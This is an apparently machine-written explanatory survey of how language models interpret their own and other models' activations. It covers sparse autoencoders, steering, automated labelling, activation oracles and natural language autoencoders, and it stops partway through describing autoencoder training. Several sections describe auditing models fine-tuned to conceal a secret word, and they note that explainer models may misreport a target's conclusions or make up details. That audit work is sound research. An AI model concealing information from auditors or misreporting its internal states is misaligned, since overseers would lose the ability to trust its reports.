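# Using AI models to interpret themselves: finding features in their own activations and designing interpretability methods

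## What a model's activations are, and how a model can help study them

Interpretability research studies what a neural network's internal numbers represent and how they lead to its output. Developers decide how a language model learns but not what it learns, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that this is a safety problem. For years researchers examined networks by hand, one component at a time. Since 2023 they have increasingly used language models to do this work. These models now describe other models' internals, run experiments on them and sometimes study copies of themselves. The model being studied is called the target model, and a model that describes the target's internals in words is called an explainer model.

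### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that turns up often in this research, uses 4,096 numbers per token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms what has arrived at each token. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it:

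h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

This running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation, h. Because each layer only adds to the list, the activation after layer 20 is the token's starting list plus everything the first 20 layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

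Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations exactly, but interpreting them is hard. A thousand-token document produces about four million numbers at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers can start with single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. Early studies found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept gets a direction, the concepts can share the space with a little interference, and each neuron helps represent many of them. Barez and colleagues still class this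 as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual entries of the list, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them. This is another reason not to interpret the numbers one at a time.

Researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that represent concepts, such as "text in Portuguese". To measure how strongly a feature is present, they take the dot product of its direction with the activation, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This works for many concepts, but some seem to lie along curved surfaces instead of straight lines. A model may well also use concepts that no human language has a word for.

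### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a model's features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to produce one. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list z, with one entry per feature:

z = ReLU(W h + c)

W and c are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The second half rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

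ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f

Here b is a learned constant (the bias), d_f is the direction of feature f, and z_f measures how active that feature is. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the z_f when every direction has length 1. The penalty makes z sparse, meaning that nearly all of its entries are zero for any one token.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: d₁ = (1, 0) for Portuguese, d₂ = (0, 1) for contracts, and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for contracts in Portuguese. Let b be (0.5, 0.5), and let a token in a Portuguese contract have the activation h = (3.6, 4.4). With z = (0, 0, 5), the rebuilt activation is (0.5, 0.5) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.5, 4.5), which has a squared error of 0.02. With z = (3.1, 3.9, 0), the rebuilt activation equals h, but the entries of z sum to 7. At λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.02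 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.52 for the first z and 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.70 for the second, so training favours the slightly less accurate rebuild that uses one feature.

The same sum shows a known defect of SAEs called feature absorption. The text is in Portuguese, but the Portuguese feature is off because a more specific feature activates in its place. In a real case from the survey, a "starts with S" feature does not activate on the word "short". A feature with a sensible label can therefore fail to activate in cases that the label covers.

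SAEs work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. Their dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. One feature's strongest activations were essentially all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included other landmarks.

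However, about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Repeatability is a bigger worry, because when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features reappear. So it is risky to treat a feature as a part that the model really has. It is a usable piece of one decomposition among several that rebuild the activation about equally well.

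### Probes, steering and patching

When researchers already know what property they want to detect, they can train a probe instead of a dictionary. They collect activations from texts with and without the property, such as polite and rude messages, and fit a small classifier, usually a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, score = w · h + b. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the activation contains the information, but later layers may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also learn patterns that have little to do with the property. To check for this, researchers often train the same probe on random labels and measure how accurate it still is.

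Steering tests whether a direction does anything. The researcher adds a vector to the activation while the model is running,

h ← h + α d

and compares the output with the ordinary one. The number α sets the strength. The direction d may come from an SAE or a probe, or from subtracting the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another. Researchers have used that last recipe to make models refuse more requests or fewer. A large enough push in any direction disturbs a model, so a good test also needs a random vector of the same length as a control. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, included one when they tested SAE features in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The features that human experts had picked as references separated texts on a concept from other texts almost perfectly, at 98.9 out of 100. Steering with them raised the concept's presence in the model's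 replies by about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A feature can be an excellent detector and a middling lever.

Activation patching tests which activations matter for a particular answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) illustrates it with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The researcher runs the model on the Paris prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding activation from the Rome prompt. If the answer changes from France to Italy, that activation carried the information about which city the prompt named. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the activation didn't matter, because models often hold the same information in several places, and the other copies may have kept the answer the same.

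### Automated labelling

An SAE yields millions of numbered but unnamed directions. To find out what feature 31,164,353 stands for, someone has to look at the texts that activate it. The idea of giving this job to a language model predates large SAEs. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

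*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the procedure. The researchers ran the target model on 50,000 text samples and kept the twenty that activated each neuron most. The explainer received those texts with the neuron's activations and wrote a short label. To score the label, the researchers gave it to a simulator, also GPT-4, along with a text but not the neuron's real activations. The simulator predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

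If a neuron's label is "city names" and the text is "She flew from Tokyo to Paris", a simulator would predict something like 10 on "Tokyo" and "Paris" and 0 elsewhere. If the neuron's real values are 9 on "Tokyo", 6 on "flew" and 0 on the rest, the correlation between the predicted and real values is about 0.39. The prediction is close on "Tokyo" but wrong on "flew" and "Paris".

The first results were poor by this measure. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the same title that it had labels for all 307,200 neurons, but only just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones. Scores also fell steeply as the target model got larger.

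The neurons were probably part of the trouble. When the team searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, the directions it found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Some of that gap comes from the procedure, which adjusted each direction to raise this score. Still, the result is consistent with the case for studying directions rather than neurons.

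A correlation score covers only which texts make a neuron fire, not how the neuron affects the output, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged at the time. The original project had a stricter test, in which researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the model's output changes. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its GPT-4 label, and whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions gave little evidence that the neurons played a causal role.

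Researchers still use the basic loop of labelling and scoring that GPT-4 ran on GPT-2's neurons, but they now apply it to SAE features and use stronger models as explainers. Some scoring has also become more direct. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a few others, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family as the one they studied, rate how well about a thousand activating texts matched the proposed meaning. The texts with strong activations matched well. The team had more trouble testing whether a feature fires every time its concept appears, and absorption would cause a feature to miss some of those cases.

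### What the helper does, and whether it is the same model

In automated labelling, a language model, called the explainer, receives evidence about an activation and describes the activation in words. Recent methods often insert the activation directly into the explainer, where a token would normally go, instead of supplying example texts. Some train the explainer to produce known answers. Others pair it with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description, as in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026).

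A model can also run experiments. The agents that Tan and colleagues tested wrote their own sample texts, checked which of 131,072 features activated, revised their guesses and submitted one feature. An AI system can also design methods, such as a new way of training SAEs or a better scoring rule for labels. A flaw in a method affects every study that uses it, whereas a bad description misleads people about one activation or feature.

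In any of these roles, the helper may be studying "itself", a word that papers use for different arrangements. In the strict sense, the same frozen weights both produce the activations and interpret them. Patchscopes, a 2024 technique, comes close to this. The researcher takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into another run, at the question mark of a prompt like "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The pattern leads the model to put the inserted activation into words, with no extra training. However, the model can garble the activation because it has never processed activations inserted at that position before.

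Far more often, the model that interprets "itself" is a fine-tuned copy of the model being studied. Li and colleagues train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to describe features of the original, which stays frozen. They note that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, since training changes the explainer. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), both halves of a natural language autoencoder also start as copies of the target model. Barez and colleagues count such explainers as separate models, though they grant that the distinction is not sharp.

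A sibling is a model from the same family. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), the explainers start from instruction-tuned variants of the target models, which are further trained to follow instructions. The explainer and target can also differ because the target has been fine-tuned. This matters for audits, because an auditor may receive a fine-tuned version of a model that already has an explainer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models fine-tuned to conceal a word. An explainer built for the base model, applied unchanged, named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions in text that was identical across three of these models, so it could not have found the three different words from the text alone.

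Finally, the helper may be a different model, as GPT-4 was for GPT-2 and the agents were for Gemma. This is normal when the evidence consists of texts and measurements, which any capable model can use. Raw activations are harder to share because they are in the target's own internal coordinates, so an unrelated explainer needs a learned translation first. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains such translators so that one explainer can serve several model families. It describes existing methods for putting activations into words as mostly limited to models explaining their own activations. In practice, the explainer in those methods is usually a trained copy or close relative of the target, and only occasionally the target itself with the same frozen weights.

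## The view that a model can be taught to explain itself better than outsiders can

Researchers usually start an explainer from a copy of the target model because it is convenient, but many also have a theory about why this works. Li and colleagues call it the privileged access hypothesis. They predict that a model that learns to explain its own internal computations will be more accurate than other models that learn to explain the same computations.

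The argument is that a model's later layers already turn its activations into words with every token it writes, while an outside model must first learn how those activations represent information. If that's right, interpretability should improve as AI does, because each more capable model would also be better at interpreting itself.

The term "privileged access" comes from philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives a standard example: you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people would have to watch it to find out. The paper also describes a model that only seemed to have such access. After writing a sentence, the model could name its sampling temperature, the setting for how randomly it picks words. Later work found that the answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could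 have made the same guess.

### Asking an untrained model

SelfIE and Patchscopes both date from 2024 and need no extra training. In SelfIE, the researcher asks the model a question such as 'What is the meaning of "X"?' and starts its answer with 'The meaning of "X" is'. The researcher replaces the embedding of X (the list of numbers that a token starts with) with α · h, where h is the activation to be interpreted and α is a scaling factor, and the model finishes the sentence. Patchscopes is the general version, which allows any prompt, any layer and any function applied to the activation before insertion.

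The results depend heavily on α. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an SAE feature that activates on event-handling code. The untrained model came close at α = 2, describing the feature as a device that detects and reports events, but it described a small hill or mound of earth at α = 1 and a formal meeting at α = 3.

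The scale α probably matters because the early layers add their outputs to the vector in the residual stream, and a middle-layer activation usually differs in length from a word embedding. If α is too small, those outputs overwhelm the activation, and if it is too large, the activation overwhelms them, including what attention brings in from the rest of the prompt. The best α differs from one vector to the next, and the workable range is often narrow. Outside that range the model still writes fluent definitions, so the researcher gets no sign that the scale is wrong. In one of Pepper and colleagues' tests, even with six scales to choose from, untrained SelfIE found a description that could activate the feature at all for only 49% of features.

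### Whether models notice injected concepts

SelfIE presents an activation as the meaning of an unknown word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic, tests a harder task, which is noticing that someone has tampered with the model's activations. To build a vector for the concept "all caps", for example, Lindsey subtracted the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capitals. Lindsey then told the model that the experimenter might inject a thought, added the vector on some trials but not others, and asked whether it noticed anything.

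When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time. In the all-caps example, Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the concept.

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a self-report introspective:

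- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- That influence runs inside the model and does not pass through text the model has already written.
- The model represents the fact about itself before stating it.

The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it, which comes from the yes-or-no question. A push towards the word "love" could make a model say that it is thinking about love, but wouldn't by itself make it answer yes when asked whether it notices an unusual thought.

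In another experiment, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. On the next turn, when asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So the model seems to consult its earlier activations when it judges whether it meant to say a word.

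Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found it in Qwen-32B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma3-27B and found no false alarms with the standard prompt. The model detected 242 of the concepts about 66% of the time on average, but the other 258 only about 9% of the time.

The ability seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, real detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Some of this training appears to hold the ability back, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in activation space that drives refusals, Gemma's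 detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't used to train the vector, with no real increase in false alarms.

It is less clear what the models detect. *Latent Introspection* cites work in which models that showed the effect could not reliably tell tampered activations from a matched change to the input text. They may detect that something is odd but not that the oddity is internal.

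For interpretability, naming the concept matters more than noticing it, but naming is also easier to explain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that a model's ability to output "bread" is unsurprising if someone has added a "bread" direction in a late layer. A 20% success rate is also far too low for a working tool, and Lindsey warns that models may make up the extra details they offer about the experience.

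### Training a model to answer questions about activations

LatentQA trains the explainer on questions with known answers. As Barez and colleagues describe it, an off-the-shelf commercial model writes prompts that give the target some attribute, such as a persona, along with questions and answers about that attribute. The researchers record the target's activations as it processes each prompt. The explainer then learns to answer the questions from those activations, which also trains it to read inserted activations.

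Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training in the hope that the explainer would then answer questions unlike any it had practised. They call the result an activation oracle. Its roughly one million training examples cover three tasks:

- About 64,000 examples ask about the target's system prompt, the standing instructions for a conversation. If the instructions were to act like a pirate, the oracle might have to describe the assistant's tone.
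- Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive.
- The remaining 600,000 ask the oracle to write the tokens that came just before or after the activations. This task needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like.

To deal with the scale problem, the oracle's input matches the lengths of the vectors. Each activation v goes in at a placeholder token whose own activation is h:

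h ← h + |h| · v / |v|

If h has length 10 and v has length 300, the oracle receives h plus a vector of length 10 that points in v's direction. The original length of v doesn't affect the input, so nobody has to tune α. Training took only about 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

The best-known test uses 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues asked each model for the word, recorded its activations while it refused, and then asked the oracle to name the word from those activations. The oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had trained only on activations from the original Gemma. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracle could not have copied it from the input. This matters because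 *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had shown that explainers can pass some benchmarks without activations.

Still, 21% means the oracle was wrong about four times in five. It doesn't learn to express uncertainty during training, so it tends to give an answer even when it has little evidence. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, showed each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as a favourite food. Oracles for the open models got about 14% right, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

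Answers also depend on how the researcher words the question. In the secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions per task and reported the one that did better on a separate validation set. That is fair in a benchmark, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret has no way to choose between them. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) measured the effect of wording using activations from passages in which the target had already written its answer. The oracle got 2 of 16 right when asked what answer the model was going to give, and 7 of 16 when asked, with the same activations, what the model was recommending. Only a question that named the possible answers worked well enough to pass the researchers' check. So if an oracle finds nothing, the question may be the reason, and the result is informative only if the same wording has worked on a case with a known answer.

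Anthropic's shorter account of the method raises a more basic worry, that an oracle may present its own inferences as the target's. Suppose a target has picked up several clues about a user but has never concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine the clues itself and answer "Irish", which would misreport the target's conclusions even if the guess about the user was right. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) now tests separately for made-up answers and for oracles that only recover the input text, and it describes evaluating oracles as hard.

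None of this settles the privileged access hypothesis, because Karvonen and colleagues trained every oracle starting from the model it would explain. Researchers have to train other models on the same task to test it.

### Training insiders and outsiders on the same task

Li and colleagues did that. For each question q about a target model M, an existing interpretability procedure T supplies the known answer T(M, q). Training then minimises

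loss = −average over q of log p(T(M, q) | q)

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11. The method depends on having known answers, which natural language autoencoders do without.

They trained explainers on three kinds of question. The first asks which inputs activate a given direction in the residual stream, and the training answers are labels of SAE features from Neuronpedia, a public database. The direction goes into the explainer in place of a token's embedding, as in SelfIE. The second asks whether activation patching would change the target model's answer, and to what. The third asks what the target would answer to a multiple-choice question if a hint at the end, such as "Hint: The answer is B", were removed.

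The main experiment tested descriptions of features in the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model rated how well each description matched the label of a feature that the explainers had not trained on. Li and colleagues also tested the explainers on full activations, which mix many features. These were a new kind of input, because all the explainers had trained only on single features. Full activations have no labels, so Li and colleagues scored those descriptions by simulation, as in automated labelling. The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar training feature and copies its label.

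| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | New features (judge score) | Full activations (simulation score) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 |

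The copy of the target outperformed Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family, by about 6 points on features and by more than a factor of two on full activations. It also needed far less data, reaching 71% of its final judge score with 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

The other two tasks give the hypothesis better support because Li and colleagues had each model explain both itself and the other model. Each model explained itself better than the other did, which would be unexpected if one were simply the better explainer. On patching, Qwen predicted its own outcomes exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. When Llama was the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. On hints, Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1% with Qwen as the target, while Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7% with Llama as the target.

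Training was essential, since without it Qwen scored 5.0% on its own patching outcomes and 8.9% on hints. It predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, though Li and colleagues had picked hints that changed the answer roughly half the time.

### Shared coordinates or self-knowledge

In the table, Llama-3-8B explains Llama-3.1-8B as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B does, even though it is a different model. In a smaller replication with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored 57.1, a copy of the target scored 43.5, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. These results contradict a strict reading of the hypothesis, but they do show that models closely related to the target explain it better than unrelated models do.

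Li and colleagues' explanation is that explainers do better when their activations resemble the target's. On the same text, Llama-3-8B's activations are about 97% similar to the target's, while Qwen's are about 0.1% similar. Qwen's low figure has little to do with meaning, because two models can represent the same concepts along completely different directions.

Results from the 70-billion-parameter explainer show roughly how much a shared coordinate system matters. Its activations are twice as wide as the target's, so it needs a projection, a matrix that translates one model's vectors into the other's space. When the projection started from random numbers, the explainer scored 63.9 on features and 12.6 on full activations. Li and colleagues also tried fitting the projection beforehand on ordinary web text, without any explanations, to make the translated activations match the explainer's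 own activations on the same words. The scores rose to 74.1 and 33.8. Aligning the coordinates therefore closed more than four-fifths of the gap between this explainer and a copy of the target on features, and a little over half of it on full activations.

Even that may understate the role of coordinates, because the fitted projection was crude and left the activations only about 21% similar. A better mapping might close the rest of the gap, or the gap might have another cause. Li and colleagues gave Qwen no fitted projection, so their most striking comparison, 49.7 against 21.1, compares a model working in its own coordinates with one that had to learn new ones from feature labels.

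The baselines support the same conclusion. Untrained SelfIE scores 43.3 on full activations, about twice trained Qwen's score, so most of the insider's advantage there existed before any training in self-explanation. The nearest-neighbour lookup, which has no self-knowledge but works in the target's coordinates, scores 38.9.

Coordinates can't explain the hint results, however, because the explainer in that task is given only text. A simpler mechanism could explain them. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen still has nearly all of Qwen's knowledge and habits, so it can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out what it would answer itself. Patching seems to involve some of this too. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen to predict its patching outcomes without giving it the activation, it still got 59.9%, more than Llama got with the activation. Over half of Qwen's lead therefore doesn't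 depend on reading the activation.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier experiments in which models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. The advantage is real, but a model can gain it by doing the task itself and reporting the result, without representing its own thinking. The paper also questions what fine-tuning reveals. In one experiment it discusses, researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned preferences. The models' reports of those preferences had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real ones, compared with nearly zero for untrained models' guesses. But the training may also have stored facts about the preferences, which the models then looked up instead of introspecting.

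The copy's advantage also differs from the philosopher's idea of privileged access. A hungry person has evidence that nobody else has, whereas in the feature-description experiments the copy and the outsider receive the same 4,096 numbers, and the copy is better at reading them. That skill is useful, and Li and colleagues can fairly call it privileged access because they define the term by accuracy alone. But nothing in their results requires a model to look inward, and much of the skill seems to transfer to any model that shares the target's coordinates. This is mostly good news for auditors, who can use a closely related model as the explainer and don't have to rely on the target.

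### Adapters that leave the model frozen

Pepper and colleagues keep the explainer identical to the target by freezing the model and training only a small adapter that transforms the activation on its way in. The simplest version that worked well is

f(h) = α · h + b

where α is one number and b, the bias, is a vector as wide as the model. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 4,097 trained numbers. The training data are vectors with known descriptions, either SAE features with their labels or activations from prompts such as "Tell me about bananas" with descriptions of the topic. The frozen model tries to produce the description, and training adjusts α and b to make it more likely.

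On SAE features, the average loss per token of the description was 4.83 with no adapter, 4.54 with a learned α alone, and 1.79 with the bias added. The best of the larger adapters reached 1.62, so the bias accounts for about 85% of the total improvement.

This is suspicious because the bias b is the same for every activation, so it can't carry information about any particular one. Pepper and colleagues tested the bias alone by feeding in an activation of all zeros. An adapter trained on one set of SAE labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and one trained on Wikipedia topics produced a description of a Russian opera composer. When they trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, it wrote in capitals at low scales, and its descriptions were about as accurate as usual. So the bias mostly determines what sort of description the model writes, and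 the activation supplies the content. Most of the fall in the loss comes from the model learning the style of the labels, so it is weak evidence that the descriptions are true.

The hit rate is the better measure. The model writes short conversations to fit a description, and the researchers count how many of them activate the feature. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the adapter's descriptions had a hit rate of 69.7%, compared with 48.1% for untrained SelfIE and 50.0% for the labels used to train the adapter.

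The adapter can describe features better than its training labels do because the errors in those labels are noisy. A line fitted through scattered points can be closer to the truth than most of the points are. Similarly, an adapter with so few parameters can't memorise thousands of labels, so it has to learn what they have in common. The event-handling feature, for example, had a training label about the assistant completing a code snippet. Fifty other features had the same label, and its hit rate was 2%. The adapter described event listeners and callback functions, and its descriptions scored between 98% and 100% at the same three scales where untrained SelfIE had failed. When Pepper and colleagues gave the adapter a full matrix with 16.8 million parameters, it started to memorise the labels. Its loss fell to 0.64 on the training labels but was 1.74 on new ones.

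The adapter's lead over the original labels is partly due to how they were compared. The adapter could offer six different candidates per feature, and the best was then scored again, while the original label was one candidate repeated six times. When the label is compared along with five paraphrases of it, the adapter's lead on the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from about 20 points to 9. On Gemma-2-9B-IT the lead disappears, with the adapter scoring 38.9% and the label with its paraphrases scoring 39.1%.

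Freezing the model seems to do little harm to performance. Pepper and colleagues compared their adapters with small activation oracles trained on the same data, using two tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The oracles did slightly better on SAE features (a hit rate of 62.3% against 59.2%), and the adapters did slightly better at identifying topics (82.9% against 81.6%).

Adapters can also reveal steps that a model never writes down. Asked where the person who wrote *The Republic* was born, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues decoded activations from 500 such questions and found the name of the unmentioned person or thing in 91% of them, compared with 56% for untrained SelfIE. They counted a question as a success if the name appeared in any of roughly 6,400 descriptions, taken from every layer and 20 token positions. Among the questions where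 both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. The descriptions can therefore confirm a guess about the name, but someone without a guess would have to read through many of them.

Finally, Pepper and colleagues tested whether self-interpretation improves with size, using Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They decoded each model's activations on about 5,000 new topics and checked whether the right topic was among the 100 of roughly 50,000 topics that best matched the description. Because larger models also know more and write better, the researchers estimated a rough ceiling by having each model describe the topics in ordinary text without naming them. In the figures they published online, the adapters succeeded 74.4%, 77.2%, 81.4% and 84.8% of the time, while the ceiling went from 93.4% to 97.7%. The gap was 19 points at 7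 billion parameters, grew slightly at 14 billion and then fell to 13 at 72 billion. Untrained SelfIE stayed below 2% at every size.

These were full-matrix adapters, which get bigger as the model gets wider, so the larger models had some extra help. Adapter size can't fully explain the improvement, because the score still rose by 4 points between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which have the same width. A bigger limitation is that the prompts that produced the activations had named the topics outright, which made the test easier.

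## The view that descriptions should be judged by whether they rebuild the activation

Activation oracles and the explainers of Li and colleagues learned mostly from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic see this as the main weakness of supervised training. Researchers can only label activations whose contents they know, so they train the explainer on a narrow set of cases and it has to generalise to everything else. An auditor usually wants to know why a model did something strange in a particular transcript, and nobody has labels for that.

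Proponents of this view judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. But if a second model can use the description to produce nearly the same list of numbers, the description has preserved most of the information in them. The main training loop needs only ordinary text to run through the target model.

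Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that questions reveal too much. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question. A model told only to describe an activation gets no such hint, so the word "Russian" in its description is stronger evidence.

Training an activation oracle to write nearby tokens doesn't need labels either, so the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. But reconstruction doesn't specify what the explainer should write, as that task does.

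### The round trip

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses three copies of one model. The target stays frozen and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z into ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.

The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks for four or five short snippets describing a vector. The researchers replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with the activation, scaled to a set length. This length matters, as it does in SelfIE, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend a large one, roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time.

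The reconstructor is a copy of the target that ends at the layer under study. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, which presents it as a text to summarise. The researchers take the activation at the last token of that prompt and apply a learned matrix and a learned constant to get ĥ. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that this last step is necessary because the reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description inside a prompt, whereas the target's came from reading the original text, and the two lie in different regions of the same space. The matrix and constant map the reconstructor's region to the target's.

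Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the NLA doesn't use the original vector's length. If ĥ also has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. An error of 0 means the rebuild is perfect, and an error of 2 means the vectors are at right angles.

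An error means little without knowing how much activations vary in the first place, so researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error of a baseline that outputs h̄ for every input. If the baseline has an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. A score of 0 means that the NLA does no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it rebuilds every activation exactly.

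### How the two halves train together

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target model and can't do their jobs at first; the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each snippet as a model might represent it. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

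After that, the summaries drop out and the main training begins. Each step has four parts:

1. The researchers draw a batch of activations.
2. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each one.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each explanation, and its error gives the explanation's reward, r = −|h − ĥ|².
4. Both models update on the same batch.

The researchers train the reconstructor with ordinary regression. Its input is the explanation and its correct output is the activation, so they can calculate how each weight affects the error and adjust the weights to reduce it.

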